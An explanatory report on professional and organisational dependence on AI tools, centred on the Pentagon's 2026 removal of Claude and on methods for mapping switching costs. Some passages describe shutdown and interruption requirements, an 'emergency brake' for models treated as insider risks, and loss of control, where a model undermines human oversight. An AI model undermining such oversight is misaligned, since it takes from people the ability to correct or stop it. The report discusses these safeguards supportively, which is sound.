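# Professional dependence on AI tools and the ability to stop using them

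## What it takes to be able to stop using an AI tool

People are professionally dependent on AI tools when they cannot do necessary work to the required standard and in the required time without an AI system. Pilots came to rely on older technologies in the same way with autopilots, as did chemical plants with automatic controllers. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, this dependence has become possible across office work, because language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text) can summarise, search, draft and write code for almost any profession. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 21% of US workers did at least some of their work with AI by late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier.

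An operator is anyone who does professional work through an AI tool, such as an analyst, officer, clinician, accountant or programmer. Withdrawal is when use of a tool ends, whether or not the organisation chose to stop using it.

### Preference, dependence and lock-in

Most people who use a good tool would object to losing it, so their objection is weak evidence that they depend on it. A radiologist who finishes drafting reports an hour earlier with a language model has a sensible reason to keep it. But this is only a preference, however strong, if the radiologist could go back to dictating tomorrow, stay an hour longer and make no more mistakes than before. Dependence begins when unaided performance (how well and how fast people do the task without the tool) falls below a minimum that the organisation cannot lower, so that accounts miss the filing date, for example, or patients wait too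 long for a result. An organisation can therefore become dependent even if its staff remain as skilled as before, for example when managers double the caseload because the tool allows it and staff can no longer keep up without it.

Both conditions appeared in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a diary study in which researchers asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. One graduate student still emailed her professor in English but stopped polishing the emails, having decided that they didn't need to be perfect. An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment in those four days, since she had never coded without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. Six of the ten were students, and the researchers had selected people who relied heavily on the tools,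 so the study can't be used to estimate how common either condition is. Four days was also short enough for some participants to put tasks off until the study was over, which an emergency department can't do.

Lock-in is a different obstacle, made up of the technical, contractual and organisational barriers that make leaving a tool harder than staying with it. It includes the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost output that a particular move requires. A firm can be locked in without being dependent if, for example, its staff could do the job by hand tomorrow but it has paid for three years in advance and holds all its records in the supplier's format.

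Skill erosion, the loss of knowledge or practised ability in a task that a tool has taken over, can lead to dependence. People can also become dependent without losing a skill, as the undergraduate did, since she had never learned to code. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, causes harm while the tool is in use. It also makes people less likely to stop using the tool, because an operator who trusts the output is unlikely to find the reason to stop. Language models make this worse by sounding confident. Margondai and colleagues cite work in which models rated their own confidence at 80 to 100% whether or not they were right.

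### Stopping and replacing

An organisation can withdraw from an AI tool by no longer using AI for the work or by replacing the tool with another AI tool. If it stops using AI, people or simpler software take the work back, or the organisation drops the work. It may be able to stop but not replace the tool, or the reverse.

An intelligence cell of eight analysts might receive 600 field reports a day and use a language model to summarise them for a morning brief. Checking a machine summary takes three minutes, so checking all 600 takes 30 working hours. Reading and summarising a report by hand takes ten minutes, so 600 would take 100 hours, and eight analysts on eight-hour shifts have 64. The cell could replace its model by the afternoon, because its software works with any of three models and the analysts have tried all of them. But it could not stop using models unless its commander accepted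 that the analysts would do nothing else all day and that the brief would still leave out more than a third of the reports.

A second cell handles 60 reports. Its analysts still write some summaries by hand every week, and summarizing all 60 that way would take them ten hours in total. But the security authority has approved only one model for the classified network, and approving another takes months. This cell can stop using its model tonight but cannot replace it before spring. Both commanders could truthfully say they can manage without their current model, but they would mean different things.

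An organisation can also stop using an AI tool by dropping the task the tool does, an option people tend to overlook. If it finds that nobody read the last 200 summaries a tool produced, for example, it can stop producing them and become less dependent without training anyone or buying anything.

### Who can end the use of a tool

An organisation that decides to give up an AI tool can usually choose when, but often someone else sets the date. A supplier can retire a model, change its terms or go out of business, and a government or a court can order an end to the tool's use. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off worldwide access to its two flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. That year the US Defense Department, itself a customer,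 moved to remove Claude from its own systems. Equipment can also fail. In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other firms' websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world, according to Oh and colleagues.

The cause of losing access to a tool determines how much warning users get and which alternatives remain. A supplier that retires a model normally gives notice, which leaves time to carry out an exit plan (a written and tested plan for leaving a supplier or tool without interrupting essential work). An outage comes without notice, so only a fallback helps (the method, manual or automated, that takes over when the tool is unavailable). If an order against one supplier makes its tool unavailable, users can still switch to a competitor. An outage in a network that several suppliers share can disable both the main tool and its backup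 at the same time, leaving only what people can do themselves.

### The four layers

Dependence can lie in the model, the platform, the workflow or the people. In the intelligence cell, the model is the AI system that produces the summaries. The platform is the software, data connections and screens around it, including the link to the report database. The workflow is the fixed series of steps, some automated, that leads to the brief. Reports arrive by midnight, the model produces summaries by one, analysts correct them until five, and the commander reads the brief at six. The people bring what they know, including which colleague to ask, and what they have practised.

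A remedy in one layer may do nothing for the next. The cell can swap models in an afternoon, but if it loses the platform, all three models become unreachable together. If it keeps a manual method on paper while the schedule allows one hour for summaries, the workflow defeats the method. Oh and colleagues argue that much of the trouble in their study belonged to this layer. They read the gaps as traces of work that people had rearranged around instant help, and warn against treating them as individual failings. One participant avoided asking colleagues anything for fear of looking like someone too lazy to search, so even the habit of turning to the next desk had weakened. (Some participants did ask in the end, and two of them found people more helpful than the model.)

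In an essay that IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* dates to 14 June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the ability to switch out a company's main general-purpose model a test of its control and sovereignty. The Stack reports that he also worried about firms losing their own staff's knowledge. His advice is sound but limited, and it is convenient for Microsoft, which sells a platform on which customers can run models. A company that switches models freely within one supplier's platform still depends on that platform.

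### Why a stop button is not enough

Human oversight of AI assumes that a person can stop it. This protects people only if someone notices that something is wrong, has the authority to act and has a control that works. The organisation must also be able to cope with the consequences of stopping. AI developers have focused mostly on the control.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its MAI models. The draft requires models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and neither the business that deploys a model nor its users can override this requirement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.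 Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Nadella went further in October, in an essay about models as insider risks. He asked companies to assume that a model is compromised and to build an "emergency brake" so that an authorised person can always pause or shut it down in the middle of a task (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*). He also wrote that no important outcome should depend on a single model (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'*). Following that advice would help a company replace a model, but it wouldn't help a company that has to work without any.

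InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft test scenario that checks whether a system halts a file transfer partway without undoing completed steps on its own initiative. This is the right behaviour, but the model's part ends there, and a person has to know which files have moved, whether the half-finished state is dangerous and how to complete the job. Under Microsoft's draft, models should also discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment in their users, but that advice concerns conversations with individuals, and a model cannot keep an organisation's manual method in working order.

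Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes loss of control as the result of a model undermining human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. An organisation can come close to the same position with a perfectly obedient model if its staff can no longer work without it. Suppose a supervisor suspects a fault in a tool. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm of carrying on if it is, and *L* the loss from stopping, which the organisation bears whether or not the fault is real. To minimise the expected damage, the supervisor should stop when *pH* is greater than *L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/*H*. With *H* at 100 and *L* at 5, a suspicion of 6% justifies stopping. If staff lose the ability to do the work by hand and *L* rises to 60, the supervisor has to be more than 60% sure. If *L* passes 100, even certainty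 doesn't justify stopping, although the stop button still works. Real supervisors don't do this calculation, but they face pressure in the same direction.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why *C* tends to rise. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" dealt mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they regard the human as unreliable, then leave the human to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, two tasks that automation makes harder to do well.

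Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced controller who has spent years watching a machine may have lost the skill to do the work by hand. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the result. Even within a single shift, someone who isn't running the process by hand loses track of its current state and what it will probably do next, and has to work these out when taking over, possibly while an alarm is sounding. And since the machine handles the normal cases, the person takes over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than the routine work.

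Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers also asked operators to judge the decisions of a machine that had been installed because it made better decisions than the operators did.

She drew two further conclusions that apply directly to AI tools. First, the people who initially supervise an automated system used to do the job by hand. The system relies on their skills but does not renew them, so their successors will lack those skills. Second, the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. If an organisation introduced a language model two years ago and its senior staff cope well without it, that does not show that newer staff would.

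How far this extends from control-room work to desk work is less certain. In aviation, where the evidence is best, Margondai and colleagues report that automation leaves pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but erodes their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Analysts' and clinicians' work consists largely of that kind of thinking, which is a reason for concern but not proof that their skills will erode too. The best-known medical finding is weaker than its fame suggests. After 19 endoscopists began using AI routinely, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures did not decline significantly.

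### The case for letting skills go

Many people would answer that losing a skill to a better tool is ordinary progress. Plato condemned writing because he thought it would weaken memory, but hardly anyone now thinks literacy did more harm than good. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, which associated technology use with a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

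Practice also takes time. An accountant who reconciles ledgers by hand to stay in practice has less time for work that only an accountant can do. A graduate student in the Korean diary study said that she was a researcher, not a developer, that she could not imagine having to write code without a language model, and that she saw no reason to invest in learning. If the tool does the job better than people ever did, a manual fallback may also mean worse results for patients or clients. A fallback does not have to be manual, either. Hospitals prepare for power cuts with generators, and an organisation with three interchangeable suppliers might reasonably decide that a second model is all the fallback it needs.

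Much of this is right, and it rules out any general duty to preserve every skill. But studies of whether calculators help children learn mathematics, or whether older people who use computers stay sharper, tell us little about whether a particular professional can still do a task after three years of not doing it. Calculators also differ from AI tools in that nobody can revoke them remotely, and they make mistakes so rarely that their owners seldom need arithmetic skills to catch them. Margondai and colleagues also suggest that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative tools take over the composition of thought itself. They regard this as a hypothesis with limited early support, which seems fair.

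A skill is obsolete for an organisation if the organisation wouldn't need it even after losing the tool, because the work could wait or be dropped, or because another tool would be running soon enough. Adding up long columns of numbers by hand is obsolete almost everywhere. Summarising 600 reports a day by hand may also be obsolete in the first intelligence cell, provided the other two models are actually available. The ability to read a raw report and spot errors in its summary is not obsolete, because the analysts need it every night that the tool is working.

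## How the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, and on 5 October it announced that it had finished. In between, it fought a war against Iran, in which it continued to use Claude. The department never tried to give up AI. Rival models took over most of Claude's work, and people took back only some tasks. The case is therefore good evidence of how a very large organisation changes models under pressure, but poor evidence of whether its staff could have worked without any model.

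### What Claude did inside Maven

Maven Smart System, run by the US software company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and NATO's Allied Command Operations also uses it, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. In an October report republished by MyJoyOnline, the BBC described how analysts call up satellite images, drone footage and other data in Maven, which passed the material to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. A person who had watched Palantir demonstrate the technology said officials also used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

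Most of Claude's work was reading. A source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* described its main task as sifting large amounts of intelligence reports, finding patterns and summarising them faster than a human analyst could. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, compared it to a chatbot that sat on top of existing software. It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon, she explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

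A summary could still lead quickly to a strike. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. If commanders needed that pace and analysts couldn't keep it up by hand, the department depended on AI. Both conditions are plausible, but commanders can choose to strike fewer targets, and Montgomery gave no figure for how many the same staff could process without AI.

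The department also had no immediate replacement for Claude. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model onto the military's classified networks, and in February 2026 Claude was still the only one there. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary and the department's technology chief, said on a podcast that this was partly because Anthropic's rivals had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work alongside customers, according to the summary in Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026).

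### The dispute over terms of use

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's whole workforce. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the talks and sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

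Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department argued that the military has its own standards for using the tools it buys. It also said that both prohibitions had many grey areas and that it could not litigate individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

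Michael also worried about dependence. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down during the next operation, or a guardrail made it refuse. By Ma's account, Michael took this concern to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised they had no alternative supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the department that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in the raid.

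On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge in California, Rita Lin, later pointed out that a company could hardly be both essential and a threat. But to a dependent customer, a supplier it can't control is both essential and a risk. That kind of risk doesn't make the supplier a saboteur, though, and the legal question before Lin was about sabotage.

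Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it preferred another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following day.

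### Four dates and three deadlines

News reports and court papers give dates for the designation ranging from 27 February to 5 March because it happened in steps. Hegseth announced it on X on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March. The federal appeals court in Washington also uses the 3 March date in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The department made the decision public on 5 March, and Amodei promised a court challenge that day, Fortune (2026) reported. There were two designations under different laws, which later mattered a great deal in court.

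Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered the removal in a memo. CBS News dates the memo 6 March, but the California court dates it 5 March. Davies gave military leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and told them to start with critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to certify that they had complied by the same deadline. According to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative".

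The department started with nuclear weapons, which makes sense if the supplier is the danger, as the department officially held. An organisation worried mainly about disruption would normally start with its least important systems and learn from its mistakes there. The exemption doesn't fit the official view, because it let the department keep the supposedly dangerous product wherever it was hardest to replace.

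The deadline then moved twice. It went first from 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement, to 2 September, 180 days after Davies's memo. On 2 April Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

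Passing the order down took up much of the extra time. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. A contractor that first learned of the requirement from that letter had 54 days to comply, less than a third of the 180 Davies had allowed, and needed some of that time to find out which of its programs used Claude.

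### "Minimal" disruption or 18 months

Within three weeks of the ban, people who knew the systems had made very different forecasts. Michael told a defence conference he was "pretty confident" of meeting the six-month deadline. The department had already deployed OpenAI's models, the leading models were proving largely interchangeable, and he expected "minimal" disruption because the workflows were very similar, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026).

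Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected it to take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters, in a report carried by Military Times, that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

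People disagreed about how hard Claude would be to replace partly because some meant only the model and others meant everything that depended on it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But Maven contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Any new model also needed security approval, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon. Operators who had learned what mistakes Claude tends to make would have to learn this again for its replacement.

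The removal took a little over seven months, if the department's own announcement is right. This is much closer to Michael's forecast than to Saunders's, though it missed the original deadline by more than five weeks. The department has given no figures for lost output or errors during the change, so it is impossible to judge whether disruption was minimal. Saunders may still be right about ordinary certification, because the department wanted the new models and controlled their approval, and it was acting in wartime on the president's orders. A hospital or bank that has to wait for an outside regulator might not be able to move as fast.

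### What the users did

The Reuters report, published on 19 March, described resistance among Pentagon staff and IT contractors, several of whom spoke anonymously. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. Each new workflow would have to be rebuilt later, so the work of switching was growing in those offices during the phase-out. Developers had made AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to search large amounts of data, and were frustrated that they would lose them.

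Officials and contractors debated whether to switch quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it at short notice. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle within the six months.

Waiting for a settlement was a reasonable bet in March. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Waiting risked a rush at the end, but an office that moved early would have gone through the whole move for nothing if the two sides settled. But if enough offices wait, the tool is as hard to remove in month five as it was in month one, and its users can cite that difficulty as a reason to keep it.

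Most staff seem to have complied without enthusiasm. One official told Reuters that "no one wants to end their career over this", but thought the change wasteful. In some cases people had gone back to doing Claude's tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel. These are the only clear examples in the affair of people stopping. They show that a manual fallback existed for some work, though the official did not say how much slower it was or how much work people dropped.

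Opinions of the replacements differed. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Six months later, Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Both could be right, since the companies had released new models in the meantime. Neither offered measurements, and Michael had an incentive to report that the replacement was going well.

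At the same conference, another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the complaint was mostly about the platform. GenAI.mil didn't let users connect other software to its models or build agents, and it had no access to their inboxes. Claude had never been on GenAI.mil because the dispute had derailed the plan to add it, DefenseScoop reported, so putting Claude back on the classified networks would not have helped this official. If any of the work done at home was government work, the department couldn't supervise it.

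Organisations that had built less around Claude removed it within days. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Capital Brief reported that some defence technology firms were already replacing Claude within a few days of the announcement.

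### The test with 25 users

At the start of March, three days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon began asking operators to compare possible replacements for Claude. Bloomberg first reported this in May, and The Star republished the article as *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). A senior defence official, speaking anonymously, said that 25 "power users" in five theatre commands (the headquarters that run operations in a particular region) were trying out models from OpenAI, Google and others. These operators already relied heavily on the department's AI tools, and they worked on a platform separate from Maven.

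The testing was meant to show which models best supported military operations. According to the official, the models gave different responses to the same prompt, and the testers got better results by adapting their prompts to each model. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic's model, but the Pentagon met less pushback than it had feared when it asked them to try others. The official would not share metrics or interim rankings, though the Pentagon was considering publishing the final evaluation.

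The official's account is encouraging about morale but offers little evidence about performance. The 25 testers were enthusiasts, the people most likely to enjoy trying a new model, and they can't represent a department of three million. The test also ran outside Maven, so it left out the workflows that were hardest to rebuild. The testers' finding about prompts may be the most useful, and it doesn't fit well with Michael's remark about similar workflows. If each model needs its own wording to give its best answers, someone has to review and retest the prompts in every automated workflow before the models are interchangeable.

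### Several suppliers, one platform

Michael told the conference in March that the department had relied on one primary provider, and that no complex organisation should do that. This lesson holds regardless of who was right about the terms of use. In September he added that a sole supplier might also fall behind its competitors.

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the department signed agreements on 1 May with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. At the end of August, the department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which had launched in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. By then the platform had 1.7 million users, according to Fortune (2026).

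This is progress. If one company now withdraws a model or refuses a task, the department has already approved others for secret work. But Maven is still a single platform from one company.

### Had the Pentagon really finished?

The public accounts of how the removal ended do not fit together easily.

| Date in 2026 | Who was speaking | What they said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90% had moved. All Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month. | Vincent |
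| Early October | Several people familiar with the matter, some of them anonymous | The department was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven. | MyJoyOnline, from the BBC |
| 5 October | A department official | The Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". | MyJoyOnline, from the BBC |
| 20 November | Emil Michael | Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities". | Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), from CNBC |

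*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) made clear that Michael's 90% referred to classified AI work. The remaining 10% could account for much of what the BBC heard. Maven is harder to explain, because Michael said that all of its work had moved long before. The BBC's sources placed Claude in Maven and said that the department was using Claude in the last week of September or the first days of October, but they did not clearly say that it was using Claude in Maven at that time. Michael may also have counted work as moved once a new model was running, even if Claude was still available beside it.

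Neither side was impartial. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo that justified the designation. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, whose information may have been out of date. The most likely account is that most classified work had been moved off Claude by September and the rest around the beginning of October. Kahn, who did not claim to have watched the removal, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play". This seems right, since even by Michael's account the removal took more than six months.

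The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was still allowed to use Anthropic's products despite the ban, according to an August report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Senior officials at the agency argued that without Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The October announcement made no exception for the agency, but Michael's answer in November left open the possibility of one.

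### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk. The older law, from 2010, defines it as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

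According to her ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department had deployed it, which bears directly on Michael's fear of a model going down in the middle of an operation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the department was free to choose any supplier.

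The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the financial harm to one company against their reluctance to manage how the department bought AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anyone who was putting off replacing Claude in the hope that a court would intervene now had reason to reconsider.

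On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the reasoning in detail. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but read the 2018 law as covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. They answered the point about deployed models by reasoning that the department can't keep using an old Claude forever and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

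This argument is persuasive about dependence, because a customer can hold a copy of a model that nobody can tamper with and still need the supplier for every improvement. But it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and any other company that trains its own models, so it can't by itself explain why Anthropic in particular should be excluded. The majority also relied on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the department considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

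The majority also allowed Hegseth to remove Claude entirely rather than conduct a slow inquiry into every major contractor's uses of it. This may well be sound law, but it let the department order the removal without first knowing what depended on Claude.

In practice the government needed to win only one of the two cases, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Contractors that use Claude in federal work still face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins on appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required.

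Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. A win for Anthropic would remove the legal bar, but the department could still decline to buy Claude, and offices that wanted it back would have to rebuild their workflows again.

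## Mapping what holds a tool in place

The Defense Department began removing Claude before it knew what depended on it. An organisation that lists what depends on a tool while it is still happy with the tool can take its time and see which new dependencies it is adding. The list should cover everything that someone would have to rebuild, approve again, renegotiate or relearn if the tool were gone. Invoices and usage logs show much of this, but they miss work that people do through private accounts and colleagues who rely on a product without knowing that a model wrote part of it. Someone therefore has to ask people as well.

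### What counts as a switching cost

In 1987 the economist Paul Klemperer distinguished three kinds of switching cost: transaction costs (closing one account and opening another), learning costs, and costs that suppliers create on purpose, such as a loyalty discount that a customer loses by leaving. All three are future costs. Money already spent on a tool is not a switching cost, because the organisation won't get it back by staying.

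Let *S* be the time or money needed to move to a rival, and *v* the rival's yearly advantage in the same unit. Over *T* years, moving is worthwhile if *vT* is greater than *S*. A supplier can therefore be worse than its rival by up to *S*/*T* a year and still keep the customer. If moving takes 1,800 hours and the customer looks three years ahead, that margin is 600 hours a year. In many economic models, suppliers offer new customers a low price and raise it once leaving has become expensive, a pattern that Klemperer and Joseph Farrell call "bargains-then-ripoffs". The early bargain can make up for the later price, so switching costs don't always leave buyers worse off.

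The formula applies only if the customer can keep using the tool. If a government bans the tool or the supplier withdraws it, the customer incurs *S* however small *v* is.

### What to record

| Layer | What holds the tool in place | How it shows | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and agents tuned to one model | The same prompts give worse results on another model | Hours to rebuild and recheck each workflow |
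| Platform | Data and analysis in the supplier's format | An exported case opens elsewhere without its links and notes | Share of links and notes that survive an export |
| Platform | Security certification | Only one product has approval for the network | Months to approve a rival |
| Platform | Links to other systems | Nobody can say what would break | Number of connections, and which older systems still run |
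| All four | Budgets and contracts | Renewal comes before anyone has compared alternatives | Months already committed, and notice needed to leave |
| People | Staffing cut to the assisted pace | The team could not get through a normal day's work by hand | Unaided hours needed, divided by hours available |
| Workflow | Colleagues who expect faster output | Deadlines that only the tool can meet | How long each later step can wait |

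Combining these measures into a single score would hide the most useful difference between them, which is that only some can be reduced by assigning more people. Four people can rebuild 1,800 hours' worth of workflows in about three months. But if security approval for a rival tool takes a year, the organisation can't switch to it any sooner, however many people it assigns to the rebuilding.

### Prompts and agents

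An operator writing a prompt sees a mistake in the output, adds a sentence to prevent it, and repeats this for weeks until the results are good. The finished prompt is full of corrections for one model's faults, and usually nobody has noted which sentence corrects which fault. Anyone who moves the prompt to another model has to work that out by testing.

Platforms also make it easy to create workflows that no central team knows about. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a tool inside Maven that lets people build, test and release functions that run on language models, without writing code. The software department may have no record of what an analyst builds this way. An office can estimate how long leaving would take by counting its workflows, having someone move a sample of them to another model, and multiplying the average time per workflow by the total number.

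Suppose an office has 30 workflows that rely on an AI tool. Without the tool, each would take 40 hours to rebuild and 20 to revalidate by checking results against cases with known answers. Leaving the tool would therefore take 30 × 60 = 1,800 hours. If staff add five workflows a month, the total rises by 300 hours a month, reaching 1,800 + 12 × 300 = 5,400 hours after a year.

One person works about 150 hours a month, so two people rebuilding full time would get through about 300 hours of work. Their colleagues are adding the same amount each month, so the two would never finish unless the office stopped building on the old tool. Some Pentagon offices had this problem in March, when staff kept creating workflows with Claude during its phase-out.

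Yet each addition is reasonable when someone makes it. A workflow that takes 40 hours to build and saves ten hours a month recovers that time in four months and saves 360 hours over three years. If its builder sees a 20% chance of having to leave the tool within those three years, and leaving would take 60 hours, the expected time spent leaving is 0.2 × 60 = 12 hours. A builder who counted those 12 hours would still go ahead.

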